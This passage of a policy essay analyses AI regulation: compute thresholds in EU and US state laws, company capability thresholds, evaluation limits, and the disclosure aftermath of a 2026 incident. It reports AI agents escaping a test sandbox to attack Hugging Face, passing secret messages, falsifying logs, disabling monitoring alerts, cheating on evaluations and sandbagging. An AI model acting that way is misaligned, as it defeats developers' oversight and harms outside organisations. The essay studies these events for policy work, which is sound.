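where *C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and *D* the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the states' number. If the developer then spends 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1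 × 10²⁶ and the laws apply, because all three count computation that the developer adds after the original training run.

An outsider could check the figure from records of the chips. For example, 20,000 chips each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second need about 145 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. No developer does this by accident, and a regulator can know months ahead that a model will be covered.

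The main argument for counting computation is that a model's abilities can't be tested until the model exists, and by then the developer has already paid to train it and may already be using it internally. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler defend counting computation as an initial filter for deciding which models regulators should examine, but they advise against using it alone to decide what safeguards a model needs.

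A recital to the AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes computation as one of the relevant approximations of what a model can do, and the Act's number as an initial threshold. A company whose model exceeds the threshold may argue that the model poses no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include the size of its training data and the kinds of input it accepts, as the Future of Life Institute's copy of Annex XIII sets out. The EU therefore combines a fixed threshold with case-by-case judgement. The American state laws rely on the threshold alone, so they don't cover a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, however dangerous it is.

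Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, is more sceptical. She argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, so a threshold may not identify the dangerous models. The faster the relationship changes, the more serious this problem is.

### How quickly the number goes out of date

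Suppose that better methods reduce the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of *r* each year. An ability that once took 10²⁶ FLOP will take 10²⁵ after

*t* = log 10 ÷ log *r*

years. If the computation falls threefold a year, this takes about 2.1 years. If it falls sixfold, it takes about 1.3. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, so an ability that needed 10²⁶ FLOP on that day would need a tenth as much by November 2027 at the slower rate, and by January 2027 at the faster one.

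Estimates of the real rate vary widely. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the computation needed to recognise images with a given accuracy had halved every 16 months. At that rate, a tenfold fall would take 4.4 years. For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that it halved about every eight months, or fell nearly threefold a year. The paper's range was five to 14 months, so a tenfold fall could take from 1.4 to 3.9 years. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that the rate had reached about fourfold a year. A sixfold rate is faster than any of these, though not by much.

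An average rate of algorithmic progress can also overstate the progress of small developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the measured improvement came from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the model. Small models had improved far more slowly than earlier estimates implied. If so, a small laboratory is less likely than the average suggests to soon match today's largest models with a fraction of the computation.

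The laws provide for revision. The Commission must amend the EU's threshold when necessary, taking account of better algorithms and more efficient hardware, and can do so without a new act of Parliament. The Board of Trade had a similar power to revise the load line tables. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions by January 1, 2027 and every year after that, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. That procedure is slower than the Commission's, but much less cumbersome than the one that left American workers with exposure limits from 1968.

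Whether the compute threshold should rise or fall is less clear. Better methods are a reason to lower it, since the same ability now takes less computation. But spending on AI has also grown, and a fixed threshold covers more models every year. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, and that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A legislature that wants to watch the newest and least understood models should raise the threshold as the frontier moves. If it fears a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, it should lower the threshold, because that ability is just as dangerous once models have had it for two years.

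California has mostly chosen to have its definition of a frontier model follow the frontier. Its department must keep the definition aimed at models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The legislature acknowledged the drawback in the act, which finds that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose a catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

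A limit in dollars has a similar problem, because it loosens as chips become cheaper. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in 2024, as a stricter version of SB 53. SB 1047 would have covered a model only if training took more than 10²⁶ operations and the computation cost more than $100 million, a test that spared small companies. If a dollar buys 10¹⁸ operations, $100 million buys 10²⁶. Once the price halves, a company can use up to 2 × 10²⁶ operations without exceeding the dollar limit. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because he thought a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. He later signed SB 53, which also starts from 10²⁶ operations but mainly requires publication, whereas SB 1047 would have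 forbidden a company to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

### Computation that the laws do not count

A developer can also improve a model's answers by letting it work longer on each question. The model may write a long chain of reasoning, or produce a hundred answers and select the best. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* that on problems a small model could sometimes solve, extra computation when answering let it outperform a model 14 times as large. The gain was much smaller on the hardest problems.

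Other improvements need hardly any computation. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) examined techniques such as giving a model a web browser or better instructions. Most improved test results more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

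The state laws count the computation used for reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, but not the computation or software that a customer adds later. If such software improved a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would, the model would perform like one trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP but remain well below the states' threshold.

Distillation leaves another gap, because a developer can train a small model on a large one's answers and give it much of the large model's ability at a fraction of the cost. The Commission's guidelines address this by adding the original model's computation when determining whether the smaller version counts as a general-purpose model. The first version of New York's law also covered distilled models, with a separate test for those that cost more than $5 million to produce, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts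 Responsible AI Safety*. The amended version dropped that test. In February 2025, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* named efficiency, distillation and reinforcement learning as three developments that undermined the EU's threshold.

Computation works as a trigger despite these gaps, because the companies that use the most of it for training have so far also produced the most capable models. It would make a poor limit, because a cap at 10²⁶ operations would block a model trained with inefficient methods but allow an equally dangerous one trained more efficiently.

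### Thresholds of ability in company policies

The safety frameworks required by the state laws must explain how a company defines dangerous levels of ability, but the company chooses the levels. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two. A model reaches the High level if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and the Critical level if it could open new ones. OpenAI defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The state laws' thresholds for harm start at 50 people and $1 billion, so a company could consider its model acceptable under its own definition while the law still required it to assess the risk.

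For cyberattacks, a model was at the Critical level if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI first treated a model as High in this field in February 2026, as a precaution. On August 7 it said it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, and on September 1 it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level.

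OpenAI began to release Astra two days later, having paused in the meantime any internal work on the model that did not meet its strengthened controls. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities. The Critical level was therefore a trigger threshold, which led to a delay and stronger safeguards but did not keep the model off the market. The model still has the hacking ability, so the safety of the release depends on how well the refusals work.

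Anthropic's policy has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of a known kind. CB-2 covers models that could help with novel weapons capable of far more damage. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 that, without safeguards, the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic nevertheless judged that the model had not reached CB-2.

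Both statements can be true, because a model might help experts considerably with known weapons but not with new ones. No instrument distinguishes the two levels, so someone at Anthropic had to decide how much help is significant and how different a weapon must be to count as novel. A laboratory that tests air for silica doesn't have to make such decisions.

Companies sometimes deal with this uncertainty by treating a threshold as crossed when they cannot show otherwise. Anthropic did this in May 2025 for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI did it for the first model it treated as High. This is the reverse of the benzene decision, which put the burden of proof on the regulator. The precaution is sensible when tests are poor, but a company that takes on the burden of proof voluntarily can also drop it.

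### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards did not keep up with their abilities. Version 3.0, in effect since February 24, 2026, dropped this promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version replaced the promise with a published list of safety goals, called a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and regular Risk Reports.

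Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping would not help anyone if competitors carried on. In the company's view, if it stopped, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic also said that the science of testing had often left it unable to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, which makes a pledge to stop at that threshold hard to keep.

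Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had seen a draft. He told *Time* that the change was understandable but showed that methods for assessing risk were falling behind the models. He worried that without definite thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment when anyone raised the alarm. The newsletter *Transformer* called the change the end of voluntary pauses.

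Kaplan's argument is reasonable for one company on its own, but every other developer can make it too, so it would justify all of them in continuing even if all would prefer to stop. This supports a common rule more than it supports having no rule. Anthropic withdrew the pledge when keeping it might have become expensive, which also shows how little a voluntary threshold guarantees.

The law offered no protection here. SB 53 allows California to fine a company for breaking its own framework, which could make a voluntary promise work like a numerical limit or a ban. But the company may change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In any case, Anthropic had written a separate document to comply with SB 53 and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

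### Eleven hours or 270

Anthropic's difficulty with testing is general, and METR's best-known measurement shows why. METR gives a model many tasks and records how long each takes a skilled person. It fits a curve to the model's results to estimate its **time horizon**, the length of task that the model completes half the time. A horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds at about half the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however quickly the model works.

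In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that often cheated. Its estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, so whether the model crossed a threshold set between them would depend on the scoring method.

The way testers score cheating can greatly change a model's measured horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person eight hours. It solves four properly, fails two, and on the other four finds the answer file and copies it. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the tester discards those four attempts, and 80% if cheating counts as success. The model's horizon is therefore below eight hours under the first rule and well above it under the other two.

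No way of scoring a model's cheating is neutral. An employer who wants to know how much useful work a model can do should count cheating as failure. Someone worried about cyberattacks should hesitate to do so, because a model that breaks into the scoring system has shown some ability to break into computer systems. METR concluded that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation in July were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

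Two of the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are also above 16 hours. METR had warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above that level, because it had too few tasks of that length. Higher estimates depend mostly on extending the curve beyond the data. The UK government's AI Security Institute and Anthropic both estimated in 2026 that horizons were doubling about every four months. At that rate, a 24-fold difference represents about a year and a half of progress. Regulators could not have determined whether GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded a legal limit of 50 hours.

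The measurement is more useful for trends. If METR scores every model the same way, the choice of scoring method affects the level of the results more than the direction of the trend, and the rise from a few minutes in 2023 to at least several hours in 2026 is far too large to be due to scoring. The risk assessments of the ammonia stores were likewise better at ranking dangers than at measuring them.

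### Tests that run out

Unlike a dust sampler, which works at 500 micrograms as well as at 50, an ability test has a maximum score. Once models approach that score, the test cannot distinguish a model just above a threshold from one far beyond it.

Scores on new AI tests can now rise sharply within months. When ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions, appeared in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. On September 3, ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7%. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. If a legislature had defined a capability threshold as a score on either test, it would have needed a new test before most of its rules took effect.

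Astra's ARC result also depended on the software around the model. It scored 99.9% on the same day with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing what the model keeps in memory. ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the fair figure for comparison with other companies' models, which is right for a ranking. A regulator who wants to know what a determined user could get the model to do should care more about the higher figure, and some user may later find software that does even better on other tasks.

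The tests can be wrong. In June 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, its mathematics test. OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, and found that at least 59.4% had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. It had chosen problems that models often failed, so the share in the whole test is lower, but those problems determine whether a model falls short of a threshold.

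### Models that can recognise a test

Unlike coal dust, a language model may behave differently when it is being measured. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Given one of each, the best model would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

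A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes the result. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers examined this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing internal patterns associated with recognising a test. The model then behaved worse in some cases, so its good behaviour in the ordinary tests had depended partly on signs that it was being tested. This evidence concerns conduct, such as honesty, and is little help in judging whether a model would hide an ability.

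Models can hide an ability, at least when instructed to. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues prompted models to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects and normally on others, and the models complied. No one has shown that a released model did this unprompted to stay below a legal threshold. But a company with a product to sell would have a reason to test half-heartedly, much as mine operators had a reason to sample on slow days.

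Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues found a partial remedy in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. Further training on a few good examples often restored the ability. The method needs someone who can supply good examples and has permission to retrain the model. Outside testers seldom have that permission.

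### What outside testers can still establish

Testers can show that a model is above a capability threshold much more easily than they can show that it is below one. If a tester watches a model break into a well-defended system without help, the model has that ability, regardless of any dispute about scoring or recognition. Repeated failure is much weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability. A model that fails all of 100 attempts could still have a true success rate of 3%, since a model with that rate fails 100 times in a row in about one case in 20. At that rate, someone who ran it 1,000 times could expect 30 successes.

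They can also compare models under the same conditions. On September 28, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported on simulated attacks by a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model, without being asked, completed an attack through a software supplier on targets outside its assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs. The simulation cannot measure how often Astra would do this in real use with the filters on. But because both models took the same test, the difference is good evidence that the newer one is more dangerous without safeguards.

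The most direct way to measure a threshold like CB-1 is to give people the model and see what they can do with it. In the summer of 2025, researchers gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks like those needed to produce a virus. Half could use AI models and half only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those without completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be chance. A broader analysis across the tasks suggested that AI multiplied the chance of success by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

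That range includes both a slight hindrance and substantial help. The trial therefore could not have shown whether the models exceeded the limit in the earlier example of biological attacks, which was a 50% increase in each group's chance of success. A trial with four times as many people would roughly halve the uncertainty. However, companies had already replaced the tested models by the time this trial's results appeared, and there is still no comparable result for 2026 models.

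All of this work depends on access. The UK institute could switch off Astra's filters and test it before release only because OpenAI agreed. California and New York require a large developer to describe how it uses outside assessors, but not to give any assessor access. The auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 must check whether a company has complied with the law and how well its internal controls work, but they do not have to measure what its models can do. According to Infobae, New York has opened a research centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced systems independently and help the state review safety frameworks. The RAISE Act does not give the centre the right to examine a model before its release.

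## What AI transparency reports and incident disclosures have changed

Outside testers have no general right to examine a model, so the public learns about advanced AI mostly from what developers publish and from incidents that come to light. Routine reports have changed little so far. An incident in July 2026 led to pauses in training, new state laws and a lawsuit within four months, but not to a numerical limit.

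### Scores for transparency

Since 2023, academic researchers have used the Foundation Model Transparency Index to score AI developers on what they publish. For the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering how a company builds a model, what it knows about the model's risks and how people use the model. They asked companies to submit their own reports, gathered the information themselves for six companies, and let companies respond.

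The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. Part of both the rise and the fall came from changes in how companies were scored and which ones were included. In 2024 companies could earn points by giving the researchers previously unpublished information, and they did so on an average of 16.6 indicators each. In 2025 the researchers changed many of the indicators and added companies such as xAI, which scored only 14. Six companies scored lower than the year before, with drops ranging from 2 points at Amazon to 37 at Mistral, but the changed indicators make those scores hard to compare. There is better evidence that companies became less open when they stopped disclosing specific information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training computation and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025, though its total score was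 still among the highest.

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these five want to avoid a low ranking but gain little from a very high one. The three most open companies all sell mainly to businesses, which can demand answers before signing a contract. This fits the theory that disclosure depends on an audience with leverage, but three companies are too few to prove it.

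The index measures openness, not safety, so a company could score well by fully documenting a dangerous model. Companies revealed least about their training data, their training computation, and the use and effects of their models, so outsiders cannot check these. Yet training computation determines whether the state laws apply. Companies published many test results, but often without enough detail for anyone else to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, so a high test score may partly reflect questions the model had already seen.

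### The first year of SB 53

The researchers finished this edition before California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so their scores are a baseline for judging the law. Large developers must now publish a safety framework, which most of the leading ones already did. The state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives reports under the law, acknowledges this in *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* and adds that some developers' reporting was inconsistent and insufficient. The law's main contribution was therefore to make publication compulsory and let the state fine companies that break their own frameworks.

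An earlier version of the bill would have made companies publish risk assessments of models they use internally, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Under the final version, they instead send the state confidential summaries, normally every three months. The legislature also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

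Nobody outside the government can yet tell how many incidents companies have reported, because the state does not have to publish its yearly summary until January 2027, as Goodwin notes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing in August that it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Her remark is evidence of poor oversight but does not show that any particular company broke the law. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, had already argued that the state had no systematic way to verify compliance and would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The state appears to have issued no public fines under SB 53 in the law's first eleven months.

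The main court challenge to compelled disclosure in California concerns a different law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish information about their training data. PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets* reports that xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law destroys trade secrets and violates the First Amendment by compelling speech. SB 53 is less vulnerable to the trade-secret argument because it lets companies withhold trade secrets. But a broad ruling against compelled speech could also threaten its requirement to publish safety frameworks.

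### The attack on Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. Agents running on these models exploited a software flaw to get online, then spent about two and a half days in July attacking Hugging Face, apparently to find material that would help them cheat on the test.

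Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack first, announcing on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems, without knowing who. OpenAI announced on July 21 that its own agents were responsible, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* adds that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. If the victim's security had been weaker, the attack might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

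In late August METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an independent review. According to a summary by Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the review found that about 1,200 agents discovered a message board where they could leave one another secret messages, and about 700 joined the attack. It also found that some agents falsified parts of their activity logs.

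OpenAI had voluntarily given the reviewers access and set limits on their work. They examined only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. The review therefore provides good evidence of what the agents did but little evidence of whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner. After the Piper Alpha disaster, by contrast, a judge led a public inquiry that recommended a new system of regulation.

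SB 53 played no part in this. On August 10, Jonathan Snow, a Cal OES official, told the Assembly hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had been hurt, so the attack did not count as a loss of control under the law. A Cal OES spokesperson said the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That would be a good reason to exclude ordinary password theft, but hundreds of agents escaping their developer's control is much closer to what the law was written to address.

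The gap was also foreseeable. Before the governor signed SB 53, San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line* reported that legislators had narrowed the duty to report hacking to cases of physical harm. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. The governor vetoed that bill, and Wiener has an interest in saying it was the better one. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and a means of shutting models down. An audit might have found the flaw in OpenAI's test environment, though there is no way to confirm this.

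### How other incidents became public

Later in July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had also left their test environments and entered the systems of three outside organisations. In September Reuters linked OpenAI to agents that had hijacked a German website in May, an incident the company had not disclosed. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that, after reviewing its models' behaviour, OpenAI then announced that agents had interacted in unexpected ways with the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau.

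During the state's investigation, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. The public learned of this number, the largest disclosed, from the complaint in November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are self-reported cases, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial, but the public knows the details of too few to judge.

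These disclosures had different causes, and none appears to have resulted from SB 53. A victim exposed the first attack, and OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent for long once Hugging Face was investigating. Reporters exposed the German case. Anthropic came forward without a legal order, but only after its main competitor had admitted something similar. A company gave the figure of 80 while under investigation by an official who could issue subpoenas.

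### What a reporting deadline can change

IBTimes UK also reports the state's allegation that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June. In a case like this, a deadline can do little if the company does not notice what its agents have done.

Suppose a company's agents enter a government health database on June 15. The company discovers this on August 15 and tells the government on September 10. A law requiring notice within 15 days of discovery would have set a deadline of August 30, 11 days sooner. A 72-hour limit would have set it at August 18, 23 days sooner. Earlier notice could matter a great deal if the database was still vulnerable, but neither deadline would shorten the 61 days before the company noticed.

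The actual state laws would help even less, because they require a company to report an event only if it counts as a critical safety incident. The report goes to officials in California, New York or Illinois, not to the owner of the database.

A duty to monitor would address the longer delay. OpenAI proposed one in August, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, asking that SB 53 require developers to watch models during training and testing for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose confidential information. Without such a duty, a company has a reason not to monitor its models, like the employer in the theory section who never counts injuries. But monitoring can fail, since OpenAI reported in October that some of its internal agents could suppress alerts and disable the monitoring.

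### Pauses, new laws and the White House accord

OpenAI first responded by slowing some of its own work. *Path to Astra* reports that the company paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. It paused again in September, after an agent in a training run got past restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI decided when each pause began and ended.

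AI Central's blog post *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* reports that OpenAI dropped its opposition to four California bills in September, and that Governor Newsom signed two of them the next day. The post describes the result as a state framework for independent AI audits. Newsom also signed an order to speed up oversight and study a "kill switch" for agents that escape control. In KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), the sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws asked the leading developers to go further by negotiating an agreement on the pace of development and letting outsiders verify it. The sponsors presented this as a stopgap because the technology was developing faster than governments could respond.

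On September 29 President Trump and executives from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on "super intelligence" at the White House. According to CBS News, the document describes itself as a "joint commitment" and "statement of principles". The companies promised robust internal controls, but they face no legal penalty for breaking that promise because the accord is voluntary. Trump had signed an order the previous year aimed at blocking state AI safety laws.

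The accord covers companies that operate throughout the country, but nobody can enforce it. The state laws carry fines but do not cap a model's size or ability. By December 2026, exposure had led to audits, investigations and promises, but not to a binding numerical limit. Five months is a short time to wait for one, given that Parliament passed its first Act on load lines two years after Plimsoll's book, and that Act let each shipowner choose his own line.

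### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation after the attack and sued OpenAI on November 16 under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. He wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay penalties of up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total at most 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000. The court could count violations differently, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than any fine. Such an order would bind only OpenAI, and no court has yet ruled on the case.

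The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming that it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight. Because OpenAI had published these claims, the state could compare them with the company's conduct. This is a benefit of disclosure, but the lawsuit could also lead lawyers to advise companies to keep their promises vague.

OpenAI answered that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and to its stronger safeguards. The first defence may not be enough. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 American case about a tugboat that lacked a working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the court found a breach of duty because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. The case concerned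 negligence, which is not one of California's two claims, but its reasoning applies to any defence that everyone else took the same risk.

### How much publicity achieved

The best argument for publicity is that it works quickly. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but about five weeks after admitting its role in the attack, it asked California to make SB 53 stricter. OSHA, by comparison, took seven years to restore its benzene limit after losing in court. Publicity also exposed dangers that the law had missed, since the state had no right to a report about the most serious known incident of the year.

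AI Central's post is more cynical. It argues that the companies whose engineering caused the trouble largely wrote the regulatory response, and that large firms can afford audits and legal departments more easily than small competitors. The second point is plausible, although the revenue thresholds in the state laws exempt small companies from the heaviest duties. The post also claims that the proposed remedies ignore the faulty test environment. That is too strong, because OpenAI's August proposal called for better security to stop models from getting around a developer's internal controls.

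A more serious weakness is that OpenAI chose most of what the public saw. Bonta's office says the company answered its subpoenas with publicly available material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. Either way, an outsider who has seen only a handful of the more than 80 cases cannot tell whether they are typical.

Most of the public could also do little with the information. Unhappy customers can switch chatbots, but that does not protect a hospital or a government database from a company's internal tests. The potential victims are like people who live near a factory but buy nothing from it. The people who made a difference were a technically skilled victim, reporters, legislators and an attorney general with subpoena power.

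It is also hard to say how much of the response the attack caused. In one week of September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, Anthropic published a 154-page report on misuse of its models, and its chief executive called for slower development. OpenAI had reason to be cautious in August even without the breach, because it was preparing GPT-6 Astra, which it thought might reach its Critical level for cyberattacks. Publicity about the Hugging Face breach probably brought several decisions forward, but nobody can know what would have happened if the attack had stayed secret.

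### Confidential reports and the aviation precedent

Companies can reasonably object to publishing everything about an incident at once. OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to enter Hugging Face's servers. A full public account before Hugging Face had fixed the vulnerability would have shown criminals how to repeat the attack. A detailed report might also reveal training methods that competitors could copy. Neither objection justifies keeping an incident from the government or the victim, and the first is much weaker once the vulnerability is fixed.

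SB 53 already keeps incident reports confidential, and the disagreement is mainly about which incidents it should cover. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law for avoiding rigid technical requirements and for producing information that legislators can use later. But the law can't produce that information if it doesn't cover the most instructive incidents. Ziosi and her co-authors, who also support the law's general approach, want California to make sure companies report enough about serious incidents.

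*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, proposes requiring developers to report a short list of severe events and letting them and others report lesser problems voluntarily. The compulsory list would start narrow, because a vague duty can leave officials with too many trivial reports. The paper's examples of severe events, however, include security breaches and malicious behaviour that emerges in a model. A list based on those examples would have covered the attack on Hugging Face even though nobody was physically hurt.

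The Aviation Safety Reporting System is one precedent for the voluntary part. Pilots can report dangerous mistakes to NASA, which runs the system with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Those who report receive some protection from lawsuits and from FAA penalties such as suspension of a flying certificate, and the public can read anonymised reports. A pilot who nearly lands on the wrong runway therefore has less reason to hide it, and other pilots can learn from the mistake before it causes a fatal accident.

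AI companies differ from pilots in two ways that matter for confidential reporting. First, thousands of pilots make similar mistakes, so removing a name usually hides who made the report. Only about five to eight companies are large developers under California's law, and a report about hundreds of agents attacking a model-hosting platform would identify OpenAI. Second, a company's executives may have decided to accept the risk, unlike a pilot who made one mistake. If a confidential report had protected OpenAI from legal action, California might have been unable to sue.

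Protecting individual engineers who report problems would avoid much of this difficulty, because the state could still take action against the company. Aviation also combines voluntary reports with mandatory ones, such as those that pilots and air traffic controllers must make after near collisions in midair. An equivalent rule for AI would require a company to report any case in which its agents entered another organisation's systems, while engineers could report in confidence an agent that tried to escape and failed.
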